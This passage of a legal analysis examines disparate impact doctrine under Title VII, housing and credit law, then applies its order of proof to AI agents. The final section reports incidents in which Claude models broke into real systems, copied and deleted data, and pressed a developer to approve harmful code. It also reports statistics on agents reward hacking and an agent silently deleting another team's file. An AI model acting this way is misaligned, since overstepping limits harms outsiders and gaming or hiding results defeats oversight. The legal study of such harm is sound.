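The newest part of the argument relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court decision about section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. Congress amended that section in 1982 to cover discriminatory results, and for decades courts applied it without requiring proof of intent. In *Callais*, the Court "updated" the test so that a state is liable only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the *Griggs* test needs the same change.

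The resemblance makes the argument a greater threat to disparate impact than it was in 2009. In both cases a statute refers to effects, and the Court worries that complying with it means sorting people by race. But when a court orders a state to create an extra majority-Black district, someone has to draw the map with race in mind. An employer with a discriminatory exam can comply by validating it or replacing it with a better one, without sorting any applicant by race.

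The office blurs this difference in its opening pages by quoting a short Supreme Court opinion from June 2 in *Allen v. Milligan*, an Alabama redistricting case. The justices were writing about voting when they described a "tension" with "our colorblind Constitution," and the office inserted the references to disparate impact and Title VII in square brackets.

#### Three proposed limits

The office would keep the stages of proof but make each one harder for the plaintiff. The table compares the office's reading of the law with how courts have generally applied it.

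| Stage | Law as courts have applied it | The office's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The plaintiff ties the gap to a practice; courts differ on how much explanation they require | The plaintiff must show, from the first complaint onward, that the practice caused the gap and outside factors did not |
| Business necessity | The employer proves that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The practice only has to be rational, convenient or helpful, and common requirements are presumed to be job related |
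| Alternative | Courts differ on how effective and cheap the alternative must be | It must work as well and cost no more, and a reasonable doubt favors the employer |

The change to business necessity would decide most cases about software. The employer in the running example, which has never checked its supervisors' ratings, would probably lose under *Albemarle* but would easily win under this standard, because a model that predicts ratings is at least helpful. Nearly any trained model would also meet the standard, even one with a bad target, as long as the target was plausible.

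The office's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes aptitude tests and high school diplomas, the two kinds of requirement that the Court struck down in *Griggs*. Even Duke Power, the employer in that case, might therefore have won, unless a court inferred a discriminatory motive.

The office has a better case against the 1978 guidelines. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a criterion validation study, 19 for content validation and 25 for construct validation. A small company cannot reasonably document all of this for every hiring rule. But the guidelines could be made much shorter without the law presuming that an unchecked test works.

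The demand for a clear cause would be easier to meet with software than with human judgment, at least for a plaintiff with access to the model. Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, point out that an algorithm's practices are specified and its outputs reproducible, so researchers can measure bias under controlled conditions. But the office wants plaintiffs to allege facts about causation in their first complaint, before they have any right to see the model, and most rejected applicants could not do so.

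Under the last limit, as the office reads it, a company in a dispute over measurement like the one between Upstart and its monitor would normally win if its position was reasonable.

The office's opinion also says that disparate impact protects white people and men on the same terms as everyone else. It cites *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2025 that members of majority groups do not face a higher burden when they allege disparate treatment. In recent tests, language models given résumés have often favored Black and female candidates. White men might therefore bring a disparate impact claim against an employer using such a model, although they too would have to overcome the office's three limits.

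### Kim and Johnson's reply

Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson published a response in November 2026. In the abstract, reprinted on Legal Theory Blog, they accuse the office of manufacturing a conflict with the equal protection clause and dispute most steps of the argument.

Kim and Johnson first dispute the office's description of current disparate impact law as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate." They argue that it contradicts the text of Title VII, and they are right. Under that text, employers do not have to give anyone preferential treatment because of a racial imbalance. An employer with a very large racial gap can still win if it justifies the practice and nobody offers a better one. The office can reply that it is concerned with incentives rather than formal requirements, but then it needs to show that employers respond to those incentives by discriminating.

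Kim and Johnson say it offers no evidence of that. *Ricci* is one example, and New Haven lost. The interviews with lenders described earlier provide some evidence on both sides. Legal pressure clearly changed what lenders did, but most responded by removing features and retraining, which is far from a quota. The office's worry is more convincing for developers who tell software to find the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.80, because that setting is a numerical racial target, even if the law never required it.

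They next object that the office misreads the statute's text and purpose. The best support for this is that Congress put the burden of persuasion on employers in 1991. A presumption that tests and diplomas are job related would undo much of that choice and favor employers even more than *Wards Cove* did.

Kim and Johnson also accuse the office of ignoring decades of Supreme Court decisions that applied and upheld the standard. That is too strong, because the office discusses many of those decisions, but it does draw limits from them that the justices did not state. When the Court has interpreted a statute and Congress has then amended it to confirm that interpretation, judges usually leave further changes to Congress. *Callais* shows that the present Court does not always do so.

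Finally, Kim and Johnson argue that Congress had the power to pass the law under both the commerce clause and the Fourteenth Amendment. The commerce power helps explain why the voting rights decisions may not carry over. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act to enforce a constitutional ban on racial discrimination in voting, so the Court could plausibly tie the statute to intentional violations of that ban. Congress can regulate private hiring because it affects interstate commerce, and a commercial rule does not have to target unconstitutional conduct. But a law passed under the commerce power can still violate equal protection, so this argument answers only part of the office's case.

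Kim and Johnson have the better argument under existing precedent, but it would be unwise to predict that they will win. Scalia's concurrence and *Callais* give a sympathetic majority most of what it would need to reject their argument. Until the Supreme Court takes a case, lower courts have to follow *Griggs* and the 1991 amendments. Crowell & Moring expect employers to use the office's arguments in the meantime.

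### Which objections depend on race

The argument that liability for effects forces employers to discriminate depends on two facts. Courts apply strict scrutiny when the government classifies people by race, and an employer can reduce a racial gap by treating individuals differently because of race. The argument is weaker where either does not hold.

The Office of Legal Counsel concedes in a footnote that disparate impact claims by older workers do not raise the same problems, because the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect classification. The opinion therefore does not cover the age claims against Workday, the largest current test of liability for hiring software. Courts review sex classifications less strictly than racial ones but more strictly than those based on age. The office still applies its conclusions to all of Title VII. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title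 VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the same rules govern religious discrimination, although the opinion focuses on race.

The argument has almost no force against liability for effects that are not measured by group. Suppose a state made companies liable when an AI agent deletes a customer's files without adequate justification. The law would be intended to pressure companies into avoiding liability by making their agents delete fewer files. Such pressure troubles the office, but here a company could respond to it without knowing any customer's race, and deleting fewer files would not violate anyone's constitutional rights.

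Somin (2024) argues that disparate impact liability is so sprawling that it violates the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to agencies without a principle to guide them. A related objection is that the law is too vague for people to tell in advance what it forbids. Both objections start from the claim that almost every practice affects some group unequally, which leaves officials to choose whom to pursue. A law against any unjustified harm by AI could face the same objections, perhaps more strongly, because it would not even list protected groups.

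These objections are less serious than they sound. The Supreme Court last struck down a federal statute for excessive delegation in 1935, and the EEOC has no power to issue binding rules on what Title VII prohibits. Courts have also long held people liable for failing to take "reasonable care," a standard hardly more precise than business necessity. A legislature could reduce the problem by naming the harms it means to cover.

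The free speech claim in xAI's suit does not depend on race either. It could apply to any law that makes a developer liable for what a model writes, whether that is a biased hiring recommendation or dangerous medical advice. The claim is weaker against a law about what an agent does, such as deleting files or rejecting an application, because states routinely regulate conduct carried out with words.

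The office's practical arguments also apply outside discrimination law. It objects that companies have to pay for studies and lawsuits over harms they may not have caused, and that this discourages them from trying new methods. Any liability without intent has these drawbacks, so its supporters need to answer the objection. But weighing the drawbacks against the harm a law prevents is normally the legislature's job, and they do not make the law unconstitutional.

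## Who detects violations, what courts can order, and the record so far

An unjustified disparity is unlawful even if no one notices it. In practice, a company has to change its model only if someone suspects the disparity, can prove it and has a reason to sue. Software makes disparities harder to suspect and prove, and the remedies for disparate impact often give people less reason to sue.

### What a rejected applicant can see

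Someone who applies for a job online and is rejected knows her own qualifications and the result. To suspect a disparate impact, she would also need to know that software had scored her and how it had scored hundreds of other applicants. The screening model in the running example passes 30 percent of group A and 21 percent of group B. Even if it passed 30 percent of both groups, most applicants in group B would still be rejected.

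Disparate impact was easier to notice with older tests than it is with software. Duke Power's employees knew about the diploma rule and could see who worked in which department. The civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains points out that companies often keep their software's data and design secret, and that some models are too complex for people to interpret even with full access. A rejected applicant also has only 180 days to file a Title VII charge, or 300 in states with their own enforcement agency.

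Some states now require employers to disclose the AI tools they use in employment decisions. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Illinois has required notice since January 2026, although the state has postponed its rules on how to give it. From October 2027, employers in Connecticut will have to name the tool, its purpose and the data it analyzes, but they will not have to say how different groups fare.

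Government investigators can look at a whole applicant pool, which one applicant cannot do. The EEOC used disparate impact to bring large cases over hiring tests and screening software, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), but it no longer pursues such claims.

In housing, local nonprofit groups handle most complaints, and their capacity is shrinking. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) reports that these groups and the Justice Department processed 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. Federal attempts to cut the nonprofits' funding had forced most of them to reduce services, so the drop does not show that discrimination declined. The figures cover every kind of housing discrimination, and more than 55 percent of the complaints concerned disability.

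Mortgage decisions are the easiest for outsiders to check, because federal law requires most mortgage lenders to report each applicant's race and the outcome, and much of that data is public. For most other loans, a federal regulation generally bars lenders from asking about race.

### What discovery can obtain

Once a lawsuit begins, each side can demand documents and data from the other through discovery. Plaintiffs challenging a screening model could ask for the application files, every applicant's scores and results, the cutoff, the training data and any validation study. The files and results would let them measure the disparity, and the model itself would help them find the cause or a less discriminatory alternative.

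Plaintiffs usually get this material only after a judge has refused to dismiss their complaint, so they need some evidence of a disparity before they can obtain the best evidence. A judge can also limit requests that are too expensive to fulfill, and can allow only lawyers and experts to see trade secrets. Attorney-client privilege may protect the company's own bias tests, as it did in *Mobley v. Workday*.

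Discovery also depends on which records the company has kept. Federal regulations require private employers to keep application records for one year, or until the dispute ends if someone files a charge. California requires employers to keep these records for four years, along with data from automated decision systems. A company could make later checks much easier by saving the score, cutoff and model version for every applicant. That would cost little, but a company worried about lawsuits may prefer not to have the records.

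### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to expose disparities without a lawsuit. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring or promotion software to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit reports selection rates by sex and race, and the ratios used in the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, does not cover age or disability, and gives rejected applicants no right to sue. Violations carry penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day.

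If the software scores people without selecting them, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median. This can miss the disparity that applicants experience. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the ratio in the running example would be about 0.79 at the median. It is 0.70 at the employer's actual cutoff and 0.55 at the high cutoff.

#### What employers published

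For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

A missing audit does not prove a violation, because the law covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot tell which employers are covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

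Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. A published ratio of 0.60 would help a plaintiff bring a Title VII case, which could cost the employer more than the city's penalties. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80.

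*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found more low ratios. It collected 116 audits from 44 reports published by November 2024, and 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. Part of the difference comes from the counting method, since each audit contains many ratios and a single one below 0.80 puts the audit in the 53 percent.

The audits were poor. Eighty-three percent were missing the race or sex of some applicants. The share of ratios below 0.80 could be 70 percent if all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group being measured, or 28 percent if their makeup matched that of the other applicants. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so readers could learn nothing about the tool from it. Some employers appeared to have posted results from the same underlying analysis, so readers could not tell how the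 software worked at any one of them.

The rules allow much of this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm and what evidence to collect. The law also places its duties on employers, although most of them rent the software from developers who control the model and its training data.

#### How the city enforced it

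In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's first two years, which found that the city was not enforcing it effectively. The responsible agency relied on complaints and received very few. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the agency. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

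The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. That will have a limited effect, because applicants cannot complain about software they don't know an employer used. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place and stop employers from quietly replacing old results. But an employer could still decide that its software was outside the law, so the city would also need to narrow that discretion.

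### What a court can order

If plaintiffs win under Title VII, a judge can order the employer to stop using the practice, to hire or promote people it excluded, and to give them back pay. Back pay covers the wages they lost, starting no more than two years before the charge was filed, minus what they earned or could have earned elsewhere. A losing employer normally pays the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts too. In *Albemarle*, the paper mill case, the Supreme Court held that an employer's good faith is not enough reason to deny back pay. It reasoned that the prospect of back pay leads employers to examine their own practices.

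In 1991, Congress added compensatory damages, for harms such as emotional distress, and punitive damages, but only for intentional discrimination. It expressly excluded disparate impact. According to Selmi's *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006), this limit gave lawyers a strong reason to present their cases as intentional discrimination, even when the main allegations resembled disparate impact.

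In the running example, back pay may be worth little to each person. At group A's pass rate, 36 more people in group B would have passed. If the employer hires a quarter of those who pass, group B lost nine jobs because of the model. Nobody can say which nine of the 316 rejected applicants would have got them, so a judge might divide the lost pay among them all. If each job paid $10,000 more than the person earned elsewhere, the total would be $90,000, or about $285 each. Few people would sue for that, and few lawyers would take the case unless they expected the court to award their fees. An order to replace the model could be worth far more, but mainly to future applicants.

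The housing and credit statutes allow broader remedies. The Fair Housing Act allows compensatory and punitive damages without excluding disparate impact claims, and the Justice Department can seek civil penalties. The credit statute allows compensatory damages, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000 for an individual. In a class action, punitive damages are capped at the lesser of $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth. The difference is smaller in practice, because housing plaintiffs normally have to show malice or reckless indifference to win punitive damages, and borrowers may no longer have a disparate impact claim.

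Even a successful challenge may not help the people it was meant to help. Selmi describes a settlement in which Bayonne, New Jersey, dropped a rule requiring its employees to live in the city. The NAACP had argued that the rule kept out minority workers. After the settlement, the number of minority employees fell, probably because of a statewide civil service exam, and a federal appeals court allowed the city to restore the rule. Counting employees afterward revealed that the settlement had removed one barrier but left a more important one in place.

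### Three settlements over software

Settlements can require more detailed changes than a court might order. The table compares three that concerned automated decisions.

| Defendant | Payment | Required changes | Measurement of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | $115,054 civil penalty | Stop using one ad-targeting tool for housing ads and build a system to even out who sees them | Numerical targets and an outside reviewer |
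| SafeRent, 2024 | About $2.3 million | Stop scoring applicants with housing vouchers unless an outside expert validates the score | No public figures on acceptance rates |
| Earnest, 2025 | $2.5 million | Test its lending models for unfair effects and set up written controls | Reports to the state, with no public figures on disparities |

*Louis v. SafeRent* concerned scores that landlords use to screen tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a federal housing voucher, had a long record of paying rent on time, but a landlord rejected her because of her SafeRent score. She and another renter argued that the score relied on credit history and did not account for vouchers, which pay much of the rent. In 2023, a federal judge let their disparate impact claim proceed, although SafeRent was not a landlord. SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing and accepted limits on scoring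 for five years.

Those limits target the alleged cause and are easy to check by looking for a score in the report. But landlords can still see an applicant's credit history and reject her for it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of acceptance rates for voucher holders before and after the settlement, which would be needed to tell whether it helped.

The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that Earnest, a student lender, had used a model that considered the average default rate at each applicant's college and so put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. She also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest's settlement directly addresses the alleged lack of testing and could also prevent problems in future models. But it mostly requires procedures, and a company can test its models every year without reducing a disparity.

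The Justice Department's settlement with Meta came closest to regulating results. Meta had to compare the people eligible to see a housing ad with those who saw it. By the end of 2023, the two audiences could differ by no more than 10 percent for 91.7 percent of the ads when measured by sex, and for 81 percent when measured by estimated race. The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the settlement's value lay in the new system for measuring and limiting these differences.

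Aleksandra Korolova, who had worked on the 2019 study of Facebook's job ads, later tested the system with Basileal Imana and others by running real ads. They found that it reduced the differences but raised the advertiser's cost for each person reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also noted that the settlement's targets were based on views rather than people, and that Meta could meet them by showing ads to fewer people in the favored group. The lending model described earlier similarly narrowed a gap by approving fewer loans to both groups.

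The Meta settlement is still the best model of the three because outsiders could find these faults. With SafeRent and Earnest, the public knows what the companies promised but not whether applicants are better off.

### How often plaintiffs win

Selmi reviewed 301 disparate impact decisions in employment cases, including every relevant decision in a legal database from several years between 1983 and 2002. Plaintiffs succeeded in 19.2 percent of the 130 appeals, and most of those successes only sent the case back for further proceedings. The table shows the 171 trial court decisions.

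| Year | Decisions | Plaintiff won or kept the claim alive | Plaintiff won outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 25 | 12 | 11 |
| 1987 | 31 | 9 | 7 |
| 1991 | 35 | 10 | 4 |
| 1996 | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| 1999 | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| 2002 | 30 | 4 | 2 |

Overall, plaintiffs succeeded in 25.1 percent of the trial court decisions, or 16.9 percent counting only final rulings. Selmi cites studies that found success rates of roughly 35 percent for employment discrimination cases in general and 50 percent for civil cases. The comparison is rough because those studies counted cases in different ways.

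Even these figures overstate the difference disparate impact made, because in 21 of the 43 successful trial court cases the plaintiffs also won on a claim of intentional discrimination. Most of the successes based on disparate impact alone concerned hiring tests. Courts occasionally struck down other practices, such as a ban on sick leave in the first year of a job, but Selmi argues that judges were reluctant to interfere with common business practices. He sees the business necessity defense, more than the prima facie case, as the main obstacle for plaintiffs.

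The low success rate after 1991 is surprising because Congress had just made the employer's defense harder. In *Decline of Title VII Disparate Impact*, Songer (2005) studied randomly selected cases brought by Black plaintiffs and found that the plaintiffs became much less likely to win after the 1991 Act. Songer attributes part of the decline to conservative judges deciding a larger share of cases. The new damages may also have contributed if they led lawyers to bring their strongest cases as claims of intentional discrimination.

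The record in housing is similar. Seicshnaydre (2013) found that plaintiffs got a positive outcome in only 20 percent of the disparate impact claims that appeals courts considered. Those courts upheld 83.8 percent of defendants' victories but only 33.3 percent of plaintiffs'. *Pleading for Housing Justice* (Morris-Sammons 2025) argues that the causation requirement in *Inclusive Communities*, decided two years after Seicshnaydre's study, has made housing claims even harder. None of these counts measures how plaintiffs fare when they challenge trained models.

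### A weak rule or an effective deterrent

A low success rate for plaintiffs can mean that the law is weak, but it can also mean that most employers obey it. Suppose 1,000 employers use legally doubtful hiring tests. If the law deters them, 900 might fix or drop their tests, 80 might settle, and 20 might fight in court, with 4 of those losing. If the law is weak, 980 might keep their tests and never be sued, while 20 fight and 4 lose. Plaintiffs win 20 percent of the court fights in both cases, but the law leads far more employers to change their tests in the first.

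The history of hiring tests after *Griggs* partly supports the deterrence explanation. Selmi reports that many early challenges succeeded because employers had made little or no effort to validate their tests. Later tests were more professional and better suited to particular jobs, and courts upheld more of them. In the early 1970s, many local governments also chose not to defend their tests, some because they had not validated them adequately and others for political reasons. Some seem to have welcomed the lawsuits as a way to diversify their workforces.

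These changes are consistent with the law having led employers to improve their tests, but they do not prove that it did. Selmi also finds that courts became less concerned about the effects of tests and more willing to accept employers' studies. Better validation and more lenient judges would both reduce the number of successful claims. Court records also contain little information about employers who were never sued. To separate the explanations, researchers would need a sample of employers' tests from before and after *Griggs*, with evidence of how well each test predicted job performance.

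For practices other than tests, the evidence supports the weak-law explanation. The success rate was so low that Selmi thinks it inconceivable that employers were quietly settling large numbers of good claims. The practices he discusses, such as inflexible hours and layoffs that fall mainly on older workers, also remained common.

Legal risk can affect companies before anyone sues. Lenders told researchers that they search for less discriminatory models mainly because examiners expect it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers avoided automated hiring tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing its law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. This kind of deterrence is less useful, because the recruiters who replace the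 software may be just as biased and harder to audit.

Differences between courts offer a better test. Older applicants cannot bring a federal disparate impact claim in Florida, but they can in California. If the law deters employers, models used only in California should have smaller age gaps than similar models used only in Florida, after researchers account for differences in state law and applicants. A product sold nationwide would be less informative, because its developer might design it for the strictest state.

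The CFPB's removal of the effects test in July 2026 offers another way to check whether the rule affected lenders, since mortgage applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act but most other borrowers cannot. If lenders stop looking for alternatives and racial gaps grow for car loans but not for mortgages, the old rule was probably changing lenders' behavior even though it produced few court victories. Researchers could track mortgages in public data, but for car loans they would need lenders' files and would have to estimate each borrower's race.

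## Applying the test to AI agents that cause unintended harm

Suppose a legislature made companies liable for unjustified harm caused by their AI agents, no matter who suffers it, and told courts to use the order of proof from Title VII. The table shows how each stage might apply to AI agents.

| Stage | Under Title VII | Under a law on AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | A particular employment practice | Running a particular model with particular instructions, tools and access |
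| Effect | A protected group does worse than others | The agent damages something the law protects, more often than some baseline |
| Justification | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | Running the agent that way served a legitimate need |
| Alternative | Another practice would serve the employer with a smaller disparity | Another model, setting or safeguard would do the task with less harm |

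### The 2026 incidents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests them before release on hacking exercises in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. In four cases the model read in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic described what followed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

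| Model | Runs | What happened outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Fifteen systems installed harmful software that the model had published, and it entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | 1 | It broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped after concluding that they were real |
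| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It broke into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem after deliberately giving Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model pressed a real software developer to approve harmful code.

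In a hypothetical case with much less damage, a developer lets an agent act on live websites during a test, and the agent sends the police a false tip about an unsolved crime. The police discard the tip as spam.

### No need to prove what the model intended

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, the company had changed its mind and regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

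Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements did not match its internal state. The research model that stopped its attack may have done so by chance, because it kept going in most reruns.

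The focus on effects is the part of disparate impact law that transfers most easily to AI agents. A court that required intent would have to decide what Mythos 5 believed, which its own developer could not settle even with full access to the model. No one at Anthropic wanted the break-ins either. Under an effects test, a plaintiff could leave aside both the model's beliefs and Anthropic's intent, and start from what happened to the fifteen systems and the database.

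### Naming the practice and the defendant

A company whose records Claude had deleted could challenge at least four things: the model, the removal of its usual safeguards, the open connection, or instructions that never specified which systems were off limits. The connection and the model both look like causes. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, but the open connection would also have done no harm if the model had left other people's computers alone.

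The practice is probably best defined as the model together with the instructions and access the company gave it, just as a hiring practice can be defined as the score together with the cutoff. A developer runs the same setup many times, and four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. This weakens the objection a defendant might raise that one bad run is an accident, not a policy.

The defendant is fairly easy to identify in these four cases, because Anthropic built the models and chose to run them. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the test environment, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. A court could hold both companies responsible and let them divide the cost by contract. The British tests are closer to the Workday case, because Anthropic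 developed the model and AISI deployed it.

### Harm to what, and compared with what

Title VII lists the groups it protects and the kinds of loss it covers, such as not getting a job. A law on AI agents would need its own list of protected interests. Break-ins and deleted records would be easy to include, since the law already protects computers and data from strangers. The hypothetical false tip is harder, because it would waste a little police time at most. A legislature could add false reports to the police, but a judge couldn't apply the law to them until it did.

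Without a list, the law would cover far too much. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a collection of 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. It classes 41 percent of them as involving no real damage and 121 (3.4 percent) as severe. The largest category is overeagerness, which is often a matter between the user and the company that sold the agent.

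The missing baseline is a deeper problem. In the running example, group B's pass rate of 21 percent looks low because group A's is 30 percent, but when an agent breaks into a company, there is no group A to compare it with. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files in 1 percent of jobs and human contractors do so in 2 percent. Over a million jobs, the agent causes 10,000 fewer accidents than the contractors would, but 10,000 more than if the jobs were left undone. A judge could not decide which comparison to use by gathering more data.

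The baseline should probably be zero for acts that are also forbidden to people, such as breaking into a stranger's computer. A human baseline seems fairer for ordinary mistakes, because otherwise a company would have to justify every agent that ever made an error.

The rate also depends on which runs the parties count. In July, Anthropic reported on 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them produced the three incidents known at the time, a rate of about 1 in 23,500. By September it had searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and knew of seven such runs, or 1 in 69 million. In the British tests the rate was 21 percent. A defendant would prefer to count the 481 million transcripts, and a plaintiff would prefer the 43 British runs. The fairest count would cover only runs in which a model had both an open connection and a reason to use it.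 Disputes over who belongs in the applicant pool raise the same problem.

### Proving the cause

Causation may be easier to prove than in a hiring case, at least for a plaintiff who has the records, because an agent's transcript lists its actions in order. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lists 25 incidents involving both overreach and deception in its public *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The agent did not effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs in any of them.

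A developer can also rerun an agent with one fact changed. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it significantly less often. That is good evidence that the vague instructions contributed to the harm.

Explaining why the models behaved this way is much harder. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. A plaintiff would not need to identify a cause under the British approach in *Essop*, but the lack of an explanation could help the defendant under the strict American reading of *Inclusive Communities*.

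### Justifying the way an agent runs

Anthropic has a strong reason to run these exercises, because before releasing a model, a developer needs to know whether it can break into computers. Safeguards that block such attempts would keep the company from finding out, so it could probably justify removing them. It could not justify the open connection, because the exercise was supposed to work without one. Philadelphia's transit police had to defend the cutoff on their running test as well as the test itself, and a developer should similarly have to defend each risky feature of a setup.

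AISI chose to allow internet access, so it would have to explain how that access improved its tests. Internet access was standard in its cyber tests at the time, but AISI has since stopped allowing it. In the hypothetical case, nobody could defend the false tip itself, and the developer would have to defend letting its agent act on live websites.

Companies that sell agents for everyday work would mostly offer evidence that the agents do the work well. This evidence can have the same flaw as supervisors' ratings, because developers often judge success with an automatic check, and an agent may find a way to pass the check without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

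*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average but solved the task without cheating only 26.1 percent of the time. A company that relied on the higher figure would repeat Albemarle's mistake, because it would not have shown that its measure of success reflects the work.

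### Comparing an agent with a safer one

Plaintiffs challenging an AI agent may be able to point to a rival product as the alternative, whereas those challenging a hiring model usually have to build or describe one. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes crossing a boundary as well as fooling a scorer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

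The table combines figures from Gray Swan and Faisal, and its last column assumes a million runs like those in the test.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cases in a million comparable runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80,000 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628,000 |

A company that switched from the last model to the first would avoid about 620,000 cases of cheating. The first model still isn't harmless, because even a rate below 1 percent means thousands of cases once a company runs an agent often enough, although many of them would harm only the user.

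The small differences in the table are unreliable. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A court should not put much weight on the gap between 4.1 and 8.0 percent, but sampling error could hardly explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

A defendant would reply that the safer model is worse at the job or costs more. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, so a company may not have to accept a weaker model to get one that cheats less. Cost could be a better defense, depending on how much extra expense the law requires a company to bear.

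A developer, unlike a customer, cannot simply adopt a competitor's model. But AISI's researchers attribute cheating to training techniques, so a competitor's low cheating rate is evidence that better training can reduce cheating.

Some alternatives don't require a new model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested simple changes that made the task environment harder to exploit. They cut the exploit rate by 87.7 percent, from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent, without reducing the models' success at the tasks. If the changes worked as well in a company's own system, they would be close to an ideal less harmful alternative. Better instructions are easier to add but less dependable. The strictest instructions that Kouremetis tried lowered cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when told not to.

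In Anthropic's incidents, the obvious alternative was an isolated test environment. The company has since hardened its environments and set requirements for outside partners, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of fault, but if the defendant denies that a safer method was feasible, a plaintiff may use the repair to show that it was.

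Replacing the model would have been a weaker alternative. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A company can't refuse to use a model that does not exist yet, so these results are weak evidence of whether Anthropic should have used a different one at the time. They would matter for a company that kept running Mythos 5 after the newer models became available.

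Public rankings could also help plaintiffs meet the requirement that the defendant "refuses to adopt" the alternative. A company that has seen the results and keeps the worse model without a good reason has refused in the ordinary sense.

### Why test rates may not match use

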